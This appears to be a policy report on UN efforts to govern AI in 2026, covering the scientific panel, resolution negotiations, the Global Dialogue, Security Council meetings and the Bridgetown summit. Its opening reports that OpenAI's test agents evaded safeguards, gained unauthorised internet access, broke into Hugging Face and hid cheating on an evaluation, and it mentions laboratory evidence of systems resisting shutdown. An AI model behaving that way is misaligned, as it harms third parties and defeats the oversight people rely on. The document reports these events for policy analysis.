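In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel published its first thematic brief on the case on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It released the text before final editing so that the leaders would have it that week.

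About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They got around the test's safeguards, gained unauthorised internet access, and concealed their attempts to cheat in a cybersecurity evaluation. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is an advance on the July report, whose evidence on systems resisting shutdown came from laboratories.

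The panel offered two explanations that lead to different policies. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A government that accepts this explanation could require only better security. The graver explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. If so, making agents more capable could make matters worse, because they would plan better in pursuit of the wrong goals.

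The members define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They do not claim to know whether a severe case will occur, but they refuse to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This distinction is useful to diplomats because scientific uncertainty is a common reason for doing nothing.

The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for a UN body. It shows that the panel can respond to events ministers are already discussing without waiting for its annual report.

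### Why the panel recommends nothing

The panel's mandate requires its work to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The co-chairs therefore presented their report as a common baseline that governments everywhere can draw on, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They did not ask states to license AI developers, ban a type of system or create an inspectorate.

This restraint makes the findings easier to accept. Scientists from the United States, China and Russia can more easily agree that tests are unreliable than on who should inspect an American laboratory. Governments that oppose regulation can use the report without committing to anything. The United Nations University describes such bodies as working between science and policy without regulating, much as the UN's climate panel does.

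The lack of recommendations hurts the governments the panel is meant to help. A large country has the lawyers and engineers to draft a law in response to the finding that companies design their own safety tests. Arvenia's digital ministry learns from the same finding that it has a problem, but not whether to demand test results from developers, pay for a shared testing centre or wait for its neighbours. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* similarly criticises the panel for identifying the concentration of computing power and talent as a problem but recommending no reform that would redistribute control over them.

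In practice the members went beyond description. They wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. They also called a platform for structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical", and said one based at the UN was a promising option. Gill's office, which runs the panel's secretariat, would be an obvious candidate to help organise it. Most readers will find these suggestions sensible, but they are too general for a ministry to act on, and a government that wants to call the panel political can quote them.

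The panel's restraint seems right for its first year, as long as someone else supplies the options. It could go further within its mandate by assessing what existing laws have achieved. It plans a brief on governance instruments and how well they work, which would be more informative for ministries than another warning.

### Is the panel independent?

The most developed criticism appeared a week after the report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the panel's value depends on its independence from both industry and states, and that it has not documented its independence from either. They object that the public has to take this independence on trust, but they do not allege that anyone has captured the panel.

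The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not state the amounts or any conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests with the report. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They also object that the panel smooths over disagreement and relies on developers' own test results after warning that developers test themselves.

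They want the panel to explain how it reaches conclusions, publish records of its deliberations and set out competing views. They ask member states and the Secretariat to create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a panel member must withdraw from a decision. They also want member states and the Secretariat to pool the panel's funding, so that no government pays for a particular output, and to separate its scientific work from Gill's office, which has its own policies to promote.

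Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The critics ask whether governments filter the text, but the report says the panel had full discretion over its content. They also think the report gives too much space to catastrophic risk, but four of its seven thematic chapters deal mainly with social uses of AI, economics, human rights and culture. The point about money and interests is harder to answer, and it comes from people with no obvious wish to destroy the panel. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network.

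The issue returned in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". A conflict of interest does not prove that a donor changed a finding, and the brief published four days earlier hardly favoured OpenAI. But donors and members can also influence which risks a panel chooses to study, which would be difficult to detect in any single sentence. Publishing every member's interests would take little effort and would give hostile governments one less argument against the panel.

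Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticises the panel's definition of AI for concentrating on what systems can do and leaving out the people who design them to do it. Countries without experts of their own might have no other definition to compare it with, so sharing the panel's evidence could spread this omission too.

### The International AI Safety Report

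Others had done this work before the panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts, had come out five months earlier. That series of reports began at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The UN General Assembly | The governments at the Bletchley summit |
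| Who takes part | 40 experts, whom the Assembly appoints from the Secretary-General's shortlist | Over 100 contributing experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU |
| Who leads it | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa | Yoshua Bengio |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Secretariat | The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | The UK's AI Security Institute |
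| Control over content | The panel's members | The independent experts |

For a specialist in AI safety, the International AI Safety Report is the more useful of the two, because it has more contributors and a narrower subject. The panel itself cites the report for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that by the time governments have proof of a risk it may be too late to act, and for the point that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

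The UN panel's advantage over the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is political. A country outside the 29 represented on that report's advisory panel may see it as a British project, but it had a vote on the UN panel's members and will be in the room when they present their findings. That matters for reaching the many governments that had taken no part in earlier AI initiatives. The UN panel adds less to the scientific case than it may seem to, because Bengio is a chair of both efforts and the panel's report cites the earlier one. A ministry should not count the two reports as independent confirmations.

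### Whether governments have moved

The panel has received attention. Guterres issued a strong statement of support for the September brief and urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. But neither dpa-AFX's report nor the panel's press release names a government that changed its position because of the panel.

The most promising candidate is a declaration that 22 countries adopted on 21 September, the day the brief appeared. The countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, declared that AI must remain under human "direction, insight and control" and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call for member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.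 Such an institution would be close to the agency that he favoured in 2023 and that his advisers declined to recommend.

On the five-step scale, the declaration counts as speech, and as a change of stated position for any signatory that had previously opposed such a body. The brief probably wasn't responsible, since governments normally settle a joint text before the day they adopt it. The July report could have contributed, because ministries had had it for almost three months. But they had also been reading about the Hugging Face breach since July, and a real attack by AI agents may have persuaded more ministers than any summary of the research. Separating the two influences would require comparing what the 22 governments said in June with what they said in August, and asking the officials who drafted the declaration what they had read.

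## How national positions form in General Assembly talks

The 22 governments behind the September declaration chose whom to work with. A General Assembly resolution has to suit far more countries, and diplomats can spend months negotiating one. In 2025 they took eight months to agree on the terms of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Outsiders can use the drafts from those talks to trace how governments changed the text and where UN officials had room to influence it.

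### From a mandate to a vote

A negotiation needs a mandate, and only governments can give one. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states committed to improving scientific understanding of AI, making national rules compatible, helping countries with little capacity, and ensuring human oversight of AI systems. They also decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance, but did not settle who would choose the panel's members or what the dialogue would produce. UN officials can only do preparatory work for a mandate, as Secretary-General António Guterres did with his policy briefs and advisory body.

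The President of the General Assembly, whom the members elect for a year, then appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators to draft the text. In November 2024 Philémon Yang of Cameroon chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025).

The two ambassadors gathered views before drafting the resolution. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they first met with member states on 17 January 2025, gave organisations three weeks in February to send in ideas, and held a second meeting on 19 February. At the end of that month they circulated an elements paper, which sorts the ideas by subject but is not yet worded as a resolution.

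Secretariat staff have their best chance to affect a text at this stage. They can write a background paper on how other scientific bodies choose their members, warn that an idea would cost money, or suggest a sentence that governments accepted in an earlier resolution. The co-facilitators are two ambassadors who also have embassies to run, so they have good reason to welcome the help. But the drafts go out under the co-facilitators' authority, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences Secretariat staff wrote.

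The first full text, called the zero draft, followed on 19 March. Diplomats went through it in five meetings, known as readings, between 1 April and 12 May. At a reading, delegations act on instructions from their capitals and say what they want to add, delete or reword.

Many small countries negotiate through a group. Kenya's diplomats represented the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, throughout the talks, according to the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Arvenia, the invented country from the earlier examples, might send its comments to Kenya's mission and never speak at a reading itself. An outsider with a proposal that would suit developing countries may therefore do better to persuade the mission that leads the group than to approach its members one by one. UN staff can explain a clause to Arvenia's one technology diplomat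 and tell her how earlier resolutions handled the point, but they are not allowed to tell her which side to take.

After each round, the co-facilitators revise the draft. According to the letter of 4 June (United Nations, 2025), they based the second revision on members' edits and on "bridging proposals", which offered compromise wording where delegations disagreed. An official who knows both camps can also help here by suggesting a phrase that neither camp would accept from the other.

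Once the co-facilitators think they have a text that everyone can accept, they put it under a silence procedure, in which any delegation that doesn't object by a deadline is counted as consenting. The two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out the fourth revision on 17 July and gave delegations until 1 p.m. the next day. A mission that couldn't reach its minister by then would have been counted as consenting. The procedure also gives a single determined government a lot of power, because one objection can reopen the text, but UN officials cannot object.

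The Assembly later adopted a different text, which suggests that at least one delegation objected under the silence procedure. The published drafts and letters do not show which one.

The record of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) shows that the President of the Assembly submitted the final draft in his own name and that members adopted it without a vote on 26 August. Any member can ask for a vote instead. The Assembly held a recorded vote when it appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 because the United States asked for one, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

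### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

A government can also lead a resolution itself, without co-facilitators. Its diplomats write the draft, negotiate with other missions and recruit co-sponsors, which are states that put their names to the text before the Assembly acts on it. The United States and China each did this on AI in 2024, and the Assembly adopted both texts without a vote.

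The American resolution, 78/265 of 21 March 2024, deals with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing AI systems for risks before they are deployed. It also called on states and others to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and asked for help for developing countries. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the resolution.

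On 1 July 2024, the Assembly adopted China's resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, which calls on the international community to help developing countries gain access to AI, on principles of equality and mutual benefit. According to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), 140 countries supported it. The United States was one of its supporters.

Both resolutions leave out military AI, and neither obliges a government to restrict what a frontier AI company builds. That helps to explain how two rivals could back each other's texts within four months. Co-sponsoring counts as the third degree on the five-step scale, but here it demanded little of either government. Washington's support did not last long either. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that by September 2025 the White House's science and technology director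 was rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

### What changed on the way to resolution 79/325

The table traces three questions through the 2025 drafts. Its entries for the first two drafts are based on *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, both from CADE, a civil society project that follows digital diplomacy.

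| Text | Who chooses the panel | What the Dialogue leads to | How governments question the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, 22 September 2024 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts to lead it, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs | At the Dialogue |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 experts; states elect half the committee and the Secretary-General picks the other half | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt | In a new "Plenary on AI", twice a year |
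| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in the 2027 review of the compact | In the Assembly, once a year |
| Revision 3, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts per nationality | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | In the Assembly, up to twice a year |
| Revision 4, 17 July | The same, but without the promise to consider states' nominations, and with a limit per employer or institution instead of per nationality | A negotiated declaration, as an input to the review | In the Assembly, up to twice a year |
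| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | The same, with the promise restored and both limits in force | Consultations to agree "common understandings", as an input to the review | In the Assembly, up to twice a year |

The drafts suggest that governments argued longest over what the dialogue should lead to. Under the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the Assembly would have adopted a resolution on AI governance before the review of the compact. The fourth revision, three weeks later, replaced the resolution with a declaration. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes this as the main substantive change. Under the adopted text, governments need only agree on common understandings about priorities, and the co-chairs of the second dialogue will lead the consultations. A common understanding might still be useful,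 but a government can accept one more easily than a resolution that others will cite against it.

This weakening went against the stated wishes of the G77, which had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The papers do not show who asked for the softer wording, and the United States' later position is not enough to establish that it did.

Outsiders know more about the Plenary on AI, a standing body of governments that was in the first revision but not the second. The G77 wanted the new institutions under a strong intergovernmental framework, and the Global North resisted this. The G77 lost the plenary but got part of what it wanted through meetings where the Assembly can question the panel's co-chairs and a promise to consider states' nominees.

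The G77's first priority was capacity-building, and the text on it grew stronger. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) covered the subject in two words, "capacity gaps". The third added access to AI applications and high-performance computing to the dialogue's topics, and included a new paragraph on how UN agencies could help. But the Secretary-General must support the panel and the dialogue within existing resources, and any further support depends on voluntary contributions.

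The rules on conflicts of interest also became stricter. The second revision encouraged candidates for the panel to disclose their interests, and the third required it. The European Union's representative told the Assembly that the EU had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific independence (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), which makes the EU a plausible but unproven source of the change. The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires donors' contributions to be made public, but not the experts' declarations. The panel's critics were therefore objecting partly to a gap that governments had left in the rules.

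A change of a few words widened the exclusion of military AI. In the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the exclusion applied only to the resolution itself. The fourth revision extended it to the activities of the panel and the dialogue, so the experts cannot decide for themselves to cover weapons in their reports.

The adopted resolution also gave UN officials a smaller role than the zero draft had proposed. Under the draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed the experts who ran the panel, and the text named Gill's office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff. Under the resolution, he proposes names for the Assembly to approve, and the paragraph on Secretariat support mentions none of the three bodies, though these bodies ended up doing the work.

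Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the result "mostly powerless" but able to set agendas. That is fair, though the resolution also commits governments to meet again, when they will have to answer a question about priorities together.

### The first Global Dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group.

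Across more than 1,500 submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Governments that chose capacity-building as a priority may also care about safety. The questionnaire, which appears in the OECD's reply (2026), asked each respondent to choose up to four of the themes in resolution 79/325 as priorities for urgent action, so a ministry could choose both, and many may have. Safety also depends on capacity, since a country without trained staff can't test an AI system or check a company's claims about it. Still, a diplomat who comes to Geneva with only warnings will find that many governments had hoped for help with capacity-building.

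The co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, have given two sets of attendance figures. At an event straight after the meeting, they spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Their later written summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports. The later figures are probably more accurate, because the organisers had had time to count. Even by that count, at least 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

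The delegates discussed four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. One government and one outside organisation were to co-chair each discussion, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

Governments did not negotiate a final text. The co-chairs instead wrote a summary under their own names, as the resolution required. This saved two days of argument over wording and let the co-chairs record ideas that some governments disliked, but the summary does not commit any government to anything.

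The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit from AI and govern it.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
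- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

This list has no separate point on safe and trustworthy AI, which was a separate item on the agenda. Risk appears in the first point, as something to weigh against opportunity. The list does not mention loss of control, although the scientific panel had just told the same meeting that reliable methods of control were lacking. This is the clearest evidence so far of how much influence the panel's warnings had in their first week.

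The dialogue widened participation, since most countries had taken part in none of the earlier initiatives that the advisory body counted. López said many member states had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Several experts at a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were also fairly positive, and more than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance. Aneja and Gupta, who criticise the meeting on other grounds, praise the co-chairs for asking participants what the dialogue should be for instead of assuming that it was needed.

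Others in the same closed discussion complained that the debate stayed abstract and that nobody could see a clear path forward. Aneja and Gupta argue that delegates discussed the concentration of AI development and harm to people without naming the companies and governments responsible. They want the dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits, and to give regulators practical tools such as rules for reporting incidents. They also object that military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The co-chairs could have made room for surveillance, but member states had ruled out military AI a year earlier.

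The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested in January that the dialogue could aim for a global roadmap on AI governance, but the first meeting produced a list of themes.

Both assessments seem right because they measure different things. A country that had never attended a meeting on AI governance gained a seat, a chance to speak and some contacts. Most governments that spoke reached the first degree of commitment. The summary shows no sign that any of them reached the second by changing a position on AI safety, which was always unlikely at a two-day meeting of 3,000 people. If the meeting has any effect, it will come through ministries that start writing a policy afterwards.

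Accounts also differ on whether the United States took part. Aneja and Gupta write that it was absent, but Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth. So the United States did send someone, but at working level.

### A divided vote before the second Dialogue

In November 2026 Russia showed how quickly agreement on these institutions could break down when it introduced a draft resolution in the Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions before the full Assembly does. The draft's title mentioned only support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

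Much of the draft looks familiar. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), it has 13 points, excludes military uses and affirms that human rights apply throughout the life of an AI system. Its drafters also want developing countries to have wider access to AI, and warn against letting a few companies and states monopolise it.

The committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with only about two-fifths of the UN's members voting in favour. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. Brazil, China and India voted in favour. Those voting against included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay.

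Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western states had used tricks to put off important decisions. Among the draft's opponents, Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions began. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

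The procedural complaint is more than an excuse, since Mexico voted for the draft and still asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. But Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes too, and the dispute over sharing technology is real. None of these arguments was about whether AI is dangerous, so it would be misleading to use the vote to sort governments into supporters and opponents of AI safety.

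Zambia abstained, and its delegation complained that poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue. Persuading such a government takes money for travel and staff as well as a good argument. A UN official may do more for its participation by finding a donor than by improving the wording of a paragraph.

The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have to get governments from both sides of the November vote to agree on common understandings in time for the review of the compact. The review will take place at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and members may decide there whether the panel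 and the dialogue continue.

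## Working through a willing government: Security Council meetings and the Bridgetown summit

On 16 September 2026, a reporter asked António Guterres whether the following week, when world leaders would be in New York, would be the perfect time for a summit on AI. He answered that there wasn't time to prepare one properly, but that a serious international summit made "full sense at the right moment", according to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). Less than ten weeks later, he opened one in Bridgetown with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados.

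UN officials can write a speech or a policy brief by themselves, but they nearly always need to work with a government to arrange a summit or a Security Council meeting, or to put forward a draft resolution.

### What each side supplies

A willing government can put AI on the Security Council's programme when it holds the presidency. When it hosts a summit, it can provide a building, pay some of the costs and invite other leaders in its own name. Its diplomats can also submit a proposal and vote for it, which no UN official may do.

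UN officials supply the platform, the speakers and many of the invitations. Rival governments can attend a UN meeting without appearing to side with each other. The officials also know which scientists and ministries work on the subject, and they can take the meeting's conclusions to the next UN meeting after the host government has moved on.

Without a willing government, a UN official can do little more than appeal to member states. The Secretary-General can force a Council meeting only under Article 99, which past Secretaries-General have reserved for wars and other crises. An official's invitation also carries less weight than a head of government's. If Amandeep Singh Gill's office invites the president of Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, her staff may pass the letter to the digital ministry, but if another head of government telephones her, she will probably have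 to decide for herself.

The partner government has its own aims, though, and may need the UN only as an audience. In September 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, used his speech to the General Assembly to present the AI Safety Summit his government would hold that November, as UN News reported in *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023). Britain ran the meeting at Bletchley Park and chose the guests, and Guterres attended as one of them.

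### Four Security Council meetings

The presidency of the Security Council passes to a different member each month, in English alphabetical order. The country holding it usually calls a meeting or two on subjects it cares about, and no permanent member can veto the choice of subject. The presiding country sets out the questions in a short paper and invites the briefers.

Four countries have used the chair for a major meeting on AI. In each case, the presiding government called the meeting.

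| Date | Who presided | Main briefers | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom (Foreign Secretary James Cleverly) | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Guterres wanted a new UN body for AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Clark wanted reliable ways to test AI systems. |
| 19 December 2024 | United States (Secretary of State Antony Blinken) | Guterres; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University; Yann LeCun, then of Meta | Guterres wanted people to keep control over the use of force. Li wanted more public research across borders, and LeCun wanted open AI models. |
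| 24 September 2025 | South Korea (President Lee Jae Myung) | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | Guterres wanted human control over the use of force and consistent international rules. Choi wanted AI that more countries could afford to build. |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face; Bengio | Amodei wanted narrow agreements and common tests. Delangue wanted companies to disclose incidents. |

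The first three meetings produced neither a resolution nor an agreed statement on AI. After the fourth, dpa-AFX (2026) reported that members differed over how the world should respond, and mentioned no decision. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created the scientific panel, which is the closest thing to the UN body that Guterres asked for in 2023.

It is also doubtful that UN officials persuaded any of the four governments to take up the subject. All four already had a policy on AI, and the UN gave them a larger audience for it. Britain had announced an AI summit a month before it took the chair in 2023. The United States had led the Assembly's resolution on safe and trustworthy AI nine months before its Council meeting. South Korea had co-hosted an AI summit in May 2024, and France had hosted one in February 2025.

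The meetings are more useful for the countries that do not preside. Every Council member has to send someone to speak, and a ministry at home usually has to approve the statement. In July 2023 the members included Gabon, Ghana and Mozambique, none of which builds frontier AI. A debate can therefore make a government work out its first position on a subject, but making a statement is only the first degree of commitment.

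### Amodei's proposals and the answers

The French meeting came two months after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the heads of both companies spoke at it. Altman said that San Francisco laboratories could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent".

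Amodei made the most specific requests. He told the Council that the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it were grave enough to be its business, and dpa-AFX reported three suggestions:

1. Members could make narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. They could help to build evaluation systems that keep pace with AI development.
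3. They could set common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

He also asked for stronger verification and for an international system for reporting serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

The ban would be the easiest of these to agree on, but it would add the least. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would therefore help mainly if it led governments to check what AI models can do and to require safeguards from their developers. Common tests would be harder to agree on, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a failure and would need access to the models. The tests would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to want them, though that does not make the proposal a bad one.

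Incident reporting may have the best prospects, because two briefers who disagreed about much else both wanted it. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, also asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. But he saw the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies and countries as a greater danger than the technology itself, and he warned against making decisions out of fear.

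The answers were friendly but general. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulatory body. In Hürriyet Daily News's account, none of these governments took up the ban on AI-made biological weapons, although Amodei had chosen it as something everyone could accept.

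Britain's reply will be the easiest to check, since anyone can look at the G20's agenda. But the G20 is outside the UN, so UN officials will have much less influence over how it handles the subject. All four replies belong to the first degree on the scale.

### How Barbados came to host a summit

The September meetings also gave UN officials an argument for a summit. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly, up from nearly 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) gave an earlier, preliminary count of 122. Attention clearly rose, but a leader who mentions AI isn't necessarily worried about it. The count would include Donald Trump, who used his speech to reject global control.

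Guterres had already made his main request in his last address to the Assembly, on 22 September, when he urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, 2026). He also asked them to work towards a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). By 31 October, the summit was set for 23 November (Nationnews, *Barbados to host international AI safety summit*, 2026).

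When Gill explained how the summit came about, he did not say who approached whom. He mentioned recent cases of AI systems breaking into websites and the concern leaders had voiced in September. He said that Barbados had long argued that the countries most exposed to global problems should help shape the solutions. A summit there, he said, would widen a debate that often centres on the few countries developing the most advanced systems.

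The evidence suggests that the idea for the summit came from the UN. Guterres was talking publicly about a summit by mid-September. Mottley's speech to the Assembly that month dealt mainly with the Security Council, wars and money for climate policy (Walker, 2026, *PM Mia Mottley calls for UN reform and climate action*). She met the British prime minister on 2 November, three weeks before the summit, and *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions climate, debt and the slave trade but not AI. This isn't proof, because such summaries leave things out and Mottley may have privately offered to host.

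If Guterres did approach Mottley, he chose well. She is well known for her work on climate change, and Barbados has no frontier AI lab to protect. Neither the United States nor China could easily present a summit in Bridgetown as the other's project.

It is unclear who paid for the summit. Neither Xinhua nor the Berliner Zeitung named a funder. Under a General Assembly rule, the host government pays the additional costs when a UN body meets away from its usual seat, but the summit was not a regular session of a UN body, so the rule does not settle who paid. Knowing who paid would show how much Barbados gave and whether a company or foundation with an interest in AI contributed.

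### Who came

The organisers kept the meeting small and let people join online. They expected about 150 participants, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), while the Berliner Zeitung gave a figure of more than 250, citing the UN's advance information. Both figures date from before the meeting, so actual attendance may have differed.

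Finland and Norway had agreed to send ministers. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that the Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, linked the summit to the call for control of frontier AI that her president and Norway's prime minister had issued in September. The United Arab Emirates sent Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, who spoke about language, culture and her country's own AI models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, sent a video message.

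The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, took a cautious approach. According to Global Issues, the United States was expected to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts. A diplomat can report what others said but usually needs new instructions before agreeing to anything, while experts can only help their government understand a proposal, not accept it on the government's behalf.

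The guest list also included AI executives, members of the UN's scientific panel and the heads of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Global Issues did not name the institutes. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a video message that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells AI and has a commercial interest in that spread, but many developing countries want it too. The organisers gave one of the two roundtables to access, inclusion and languages, and the other to risk management. Military AI was not on the agenda.

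### What the Bridgetown Call to Action asks

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, the hosts urge governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres told reporters that the call from Bridgetown was also for member states to begin discussing a risk management framework.

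Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and had asked for stronger institutions to manage AI risks. They had also proposed that countries share regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems, so that each country has a basic level of computing power.

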